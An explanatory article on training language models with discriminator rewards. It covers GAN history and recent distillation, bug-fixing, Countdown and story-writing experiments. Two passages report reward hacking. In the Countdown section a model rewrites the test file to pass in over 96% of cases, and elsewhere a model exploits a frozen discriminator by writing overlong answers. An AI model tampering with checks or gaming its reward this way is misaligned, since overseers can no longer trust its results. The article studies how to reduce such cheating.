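The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when h equals m for every kind of text, so 0.5 is the highest possible average reward. For the model that uses only the first style, the divergence is 0.67, so the average reward is again 0.5 − 0.67/4 = 0.33.

A model that has collapsed this far may still have trouble recovering. The ideal discriminator would give the two missing styles a score of 1, but GRPO can reward only what the model writes. If every version in a group uses the first style, they all score 0.33, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing. To recover, the model has to write in another style occasionally so that GRPO can reinforce it.

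### Success with robots, failure with text

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a discriminator to teach simulated robots and other simple machines to imitate an expert program. On nine control tasks, their method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, which involved a humanoid body, it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. A program that learned to copy the expert's recorded actions never got above 60% of the expert's performance on that task, but it needed fewer demonstrations than their method on one simpler task.

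Ho and Ermon also tested two older methods that match the expert on a fixed list of features. On a task called Ant, both did worse than choosing actions at random. They explain that if the list leaves out what makes the expert's behaviour good, a learner can match every feature on it without behaving like the expert.

Training a generator against a discriminator was harder for text than for images. An image generator can learn from a discriminator how to adjust each pixel slightly, but no slight adjustment turns "on" into "upon". SeqGAN, a 2017 system, got around this by using the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, and many similar systems followed.

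*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) found that these systems were worse than ordinary models trained to predict the next word. Most of the earlier papers had measured only the quality of the text, and on some of their measures a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. Caccia et al. also measured variety, and they tested models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours the most probable next words, and lowering it usually makes text more fluent and more repetitive.

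On an artificial test of quality where lower scores are better, the ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74 and the best adversarial system's 6.91. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved the ordinary model's score to 5.50 without further training. At a temperature near zero, it scored 4.58 but wrote the same sentence over and over. On news text, the ordinary model produced better writing than the adversarial systems at any given level of variety. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion using other measures that combine quality and variety.

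Caccia and colleagues also noticed that their model's variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. An ideal discriminator would have penalised this, so the real one must have been far from ideal. Caccia and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of the optimisation, which seems more likely than the discriminator being too small. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator of limited size can't always detect a lack of variety. If it has p adjustable parameters, it can't distinguish the real distribution from a collection of roughly p/ε² examples drawn from it, where ε is the smallest difference that counts. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that collection would contain about 100 million examples, which is too much variety for this limit to explain the drop.

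### Freezing the discriminator

Recent work starts from much better language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained five small models to answer questions as OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat does, using only the text of its answers. Their discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to a question above the small model's answer, and the small model's reward was the score its answer received.

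They also tried freezing the discriminator, which directly tests the argument for retraining. They fine-tuned a small model on GPT-5's answers, then trained a discriminator on that model's output and kept it fixed. After about 300 steps, the model had learned to exploit the discriminator by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with an average of 329 for GPT-5. With a retrained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

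Retraining the classifier didn't get the length right either. On the main test set, the largest small model averaged 322 tokens before training, 319 after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers, and 439 after adversarial training. After adversarial training, all five models wrote longer answers than GPT-5 and than they had before, so Chi and colleagues' claim that their method keeps a model's original answer lengths doesn't hold on this test set. They also chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the problem may have been worse at other points in training. Length is one of the easiest differences to detect, so an ideal discriminator would have penalised the extra 110 tokens.

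### Multiplying by a correctness check

The method that Damani and colleagues developed uses the reward

reward = C × D

where C is 1 if the output passes a check and 0 if it fails. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is

pass rate × (1/2 − divergence / 4)

This divergence compares human examples only with outputs that passed. The researchers also trained the discriminator on these passing outputs, since its score for a failed output doesn't affect the reward.

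They considered several ways of turning D into a reward. The log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), would sometimes penalize correct outputs. A correct output with D = 0.2 would get −1.4, while an incorrect one would get 0. The reward used for the robot arm that lifted blocks, −log(1 − D), is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so one output with D close to 1 could dominate a training step. D itself always lies between 0 and 1.

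A wrong answer earns nothing, so in that sense multiplying puts correctness first, as Damani and colleagues say. But the formula can still favour a less accurate model. A model that is right 60% of the time and matches the human mixture of styles earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while one that is right 80% of the time but uses only the first of the three styles earns 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27.

### Small repairs to programs

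For the bug-fixing task, the researchers used 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, each paired with a human-written fix. They prompted the model to correct the code without rewriting everything, and checked whether each repaired program passed its tests.

Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the distribution of the model's edit sizes was much like that of the human repairs. A model trained on the tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but it made very large edits and often rewrote the program from scratch despite the instruction.

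One of the printed examples has two mistakes. It stores the result of a Python command that sorts a list but returns nothing, and it uses "^" for powers, though that symbol means something else in Python. A model fine-tuned on the human repairs fixed the power symbol but missed the sorting mistake. The model trained only on tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong. The model trained with both signals fixed both mistakes and changed almost nothing else.

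Edit size wasn't part of the reward, so it is a partly independent measure. But the discriminator was given both the faulty program and the repair, and the size of the change is probably the most obvious feature for it to learn. The result doesn't show whether the model also matched people's choice of variable names or layout. A simple penalty on long edits might also have kept them small, but it would keep pushing them to get smaller, while a discriminator should also penalize edits that are smaller than people's.

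Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the discriminator's score alone. Its edits stayed small, but its accuracy didn't improve. They explain that a repair's small size is directly visible in the examples, while its correctness is only implicit.

This run gives a good idea of how far a real discriminator is from the ideal one. If the human repairs all work, a faulty repair has h = 0, and an ideal discriminator would score it 0. The model would then have to learn to fix the bugs to get any reward, even without the tests. The real discriminator evidently couldn't distinguish working repairs from faulty ones well enough for the model to learn this.

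*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), however, reports that on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, a model trained only on expert examples did nearly as well as one trained with a correctness check. According to Damani and colleagues, the system's critic is a reasoning model, so it may be able to work out whether an answer is right instead of relying on how it looks.

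### A test that the model could rewrite

Damani and colleagues also used Countdown, in a version where the model can cheat. If the numbers are 2, 29 and 54 and the target is 56, for example, an honest answer is 54/2 + 29. The model has to return two files, one with its answer and one with the test that checks it, so it can pass by changing the test.

A model trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time at every strength of KL penalty the researchers tried, including none. The penalty probably didn't help because a file with an altered test can still share most of its tokens with an honest one. Adding the discriminator reduced cheating to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as for a model trained with a test it couldn't change. Training with the discriminator alone again preserved the form of the examples, with little cheating, but improved accuracy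 little.

Multiplying the two scores mattered in this task because adding them still gave a cheating answer a full point for passing, even when the discriminator gave a very high probability that the model had written it. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

The examples in this experiment came from another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated, so an ideal discriminator should have encouraged some cheating. If the model cheats 1% of the time, the ideal score for cheating is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91, compared with 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.48 for honest answers. Cheating would continue to score higher than honest answers until the model cheated as often as the examples did.

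At least two things could explain why this didn't happen. The model started to cheat around step 30, before the discriminator learned to detect this, and the researchers kept some old outputs in the discriminator's training data. Those outputs may have taught it to keep treating cheating as a sign of the model. Alternatively, the model may have stopped cheating so completely that there was no cheating left to reward. The result is welcome here, but it isn't a faithful match to the examples. A model imitating a novelist could lose one of the novelist's rare habits in the same way.

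### Stories that the discriminator never reads

A story has no correct answer, so the researchers replaced the check with a language-model judge. An output passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to a popular human story written for the same prompt on Reddit. For the final evaluation, they used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions.

The win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean the judge had no overall preference. A model trained only on the judge's preferences won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other models. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human ones in features like these, but hardly improved the win rate.

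For comparison, the researchers let the discriminator read the full stories. It relied heavily on length, so the model's stories swung between long and short as the model adapted, and they did worse with the judge. Length was an easy way to tell the stories apart but had little to do with the task, much like the starting positions of the blocks that the robot's discriminator memorised.

In the main version, Gemini described each story in at most three sentences under each of five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. The discriminator saw only these descriptions. Training was more stable than when it saw the full stories, and the judge's scores were higher.

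However, the discriminator can't penalise a difference that the descriptions leave out. In the example with three styles, suppose the descriptions don't distinguish the second style from the third. Human writing then appears to be half the first style and half a single other style. A model that splits its output equally between the first two styles, and never uses the third, earns the full 0.5.

The instructions for the style heading ask about tone, wordiness and imagery, so a description that follows them won't record how often the writer uses "upon" or where the commas go. In the one printed story by the trained model, three of the hero's four magical tools have silver parts "in the shape of" an acorn, leaves or a pinecone, and the narrator twice exclaims "oh, the gearwork". A reader might notice this repetition, but a short summary probably wouldn't mention it. We can't tell from one story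 whether the model generally writes this way.

The evaluation of variety has a related weakness. GPT-5.5 sorted 200 stories from each source by 15 features, including tone, plot structure, descriptiveness, coherence and originality. Those five overlap with what the descriptions covered, so the evaluation partly measured what the discriminator had been shown. Verb tense, the choice of narrator and the amount of dialogue are more independent, because the instructions for the descriptions don't cover them. The study didn't compare function words or test the stories with a style embedding or an AI-text detector. It is therefore decent evidence that the stories became more human in their tone and construction, but provides little evidence about the prose itself.

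All the models also wrote at the same temperature, 0.8. Raising it for the model trained only on the judge would have made its stories more varied, but possibly worse. Given what Caccia and colleagues found, it would be worth testing this before attributing the whole improvement to the discriminator.

To train a model to imitate a particular author, a researcher would want nearly the opposite kind of description, one that hides names and subjects but keeps function words and punctuation. The discriminator could read texts with the content words hidden, like those that Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues used to train style embeddings. The model would then gain nothing by copying a character's name, but it would also get no help learning the author's vocabulary.

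### Keeping the discriminator from winning

The formula for D* assumes the best possible discriminator at every step, but researchers often have to limit the discriminator's training. If it recognises everything the model writes, all the scores are close to 0 and are little help in telling which output is better. Damani and colleagues retrained theirs only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%. This makes training more stable, but the discriminator stops learning while it can still identify the writer four times out of five.

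Chi and colleagues also found that the balance between the model and the discriminator mattered. A three-billion-parameter model scored 48.9 with the GPT-4o judge when its discriminator was the same size, but 47.8 when the discriminator had seven billion parameters. Starting with an untrained discriminator also lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

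A discriminator can also lose its ability to detect a fault once the model drops it, because the fault disappears from the discriminator's new training data. After a while, the model may be able to return to the fault without a penalty. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, addressed this in the system that Chi and colleagues had built. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps. The change raised the judges' scores by one to two percentage points, averaged over four test sets, and scores rose in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set. In one run of 748 steps, the discriminator did worse than chance once instead of six times.

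Old outputs make the discriminator steadier but slightly out of date. Suppose GPT-5 gives one kind of answer 80% of the time, and the model gave it 50% of the time in the old outputs but now gives it 80% of the time too. An equal mix of the model's old and new outputs averages 65%. The discriminator's ideal score for that kind of answer is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.65) = 0.55, and for the other kind 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.35) = 0.36. The model is therefore still rewarded for moving in the same direction, and will tend to overshoot until the old outputs drop out. With a memory of 16 steps, this shouldn't last long. Damani and colleagues took half of their discriminator's data from recent outputs and half from a sample of the whole run, so its memory was much longer. They say that their precautions reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

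Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator could tell GPT-5's answer from the model's. Over the whole run it was right about 90% of the time, with or without the old outputs. A perfect imitation would reduce this to 50%, so the models were still easy to distinguish from GPT-5 even though the judges' scores had improved. A figure near 50% would have been harder to interpret, because a weak discriminator can also score that low against a poor imitation.
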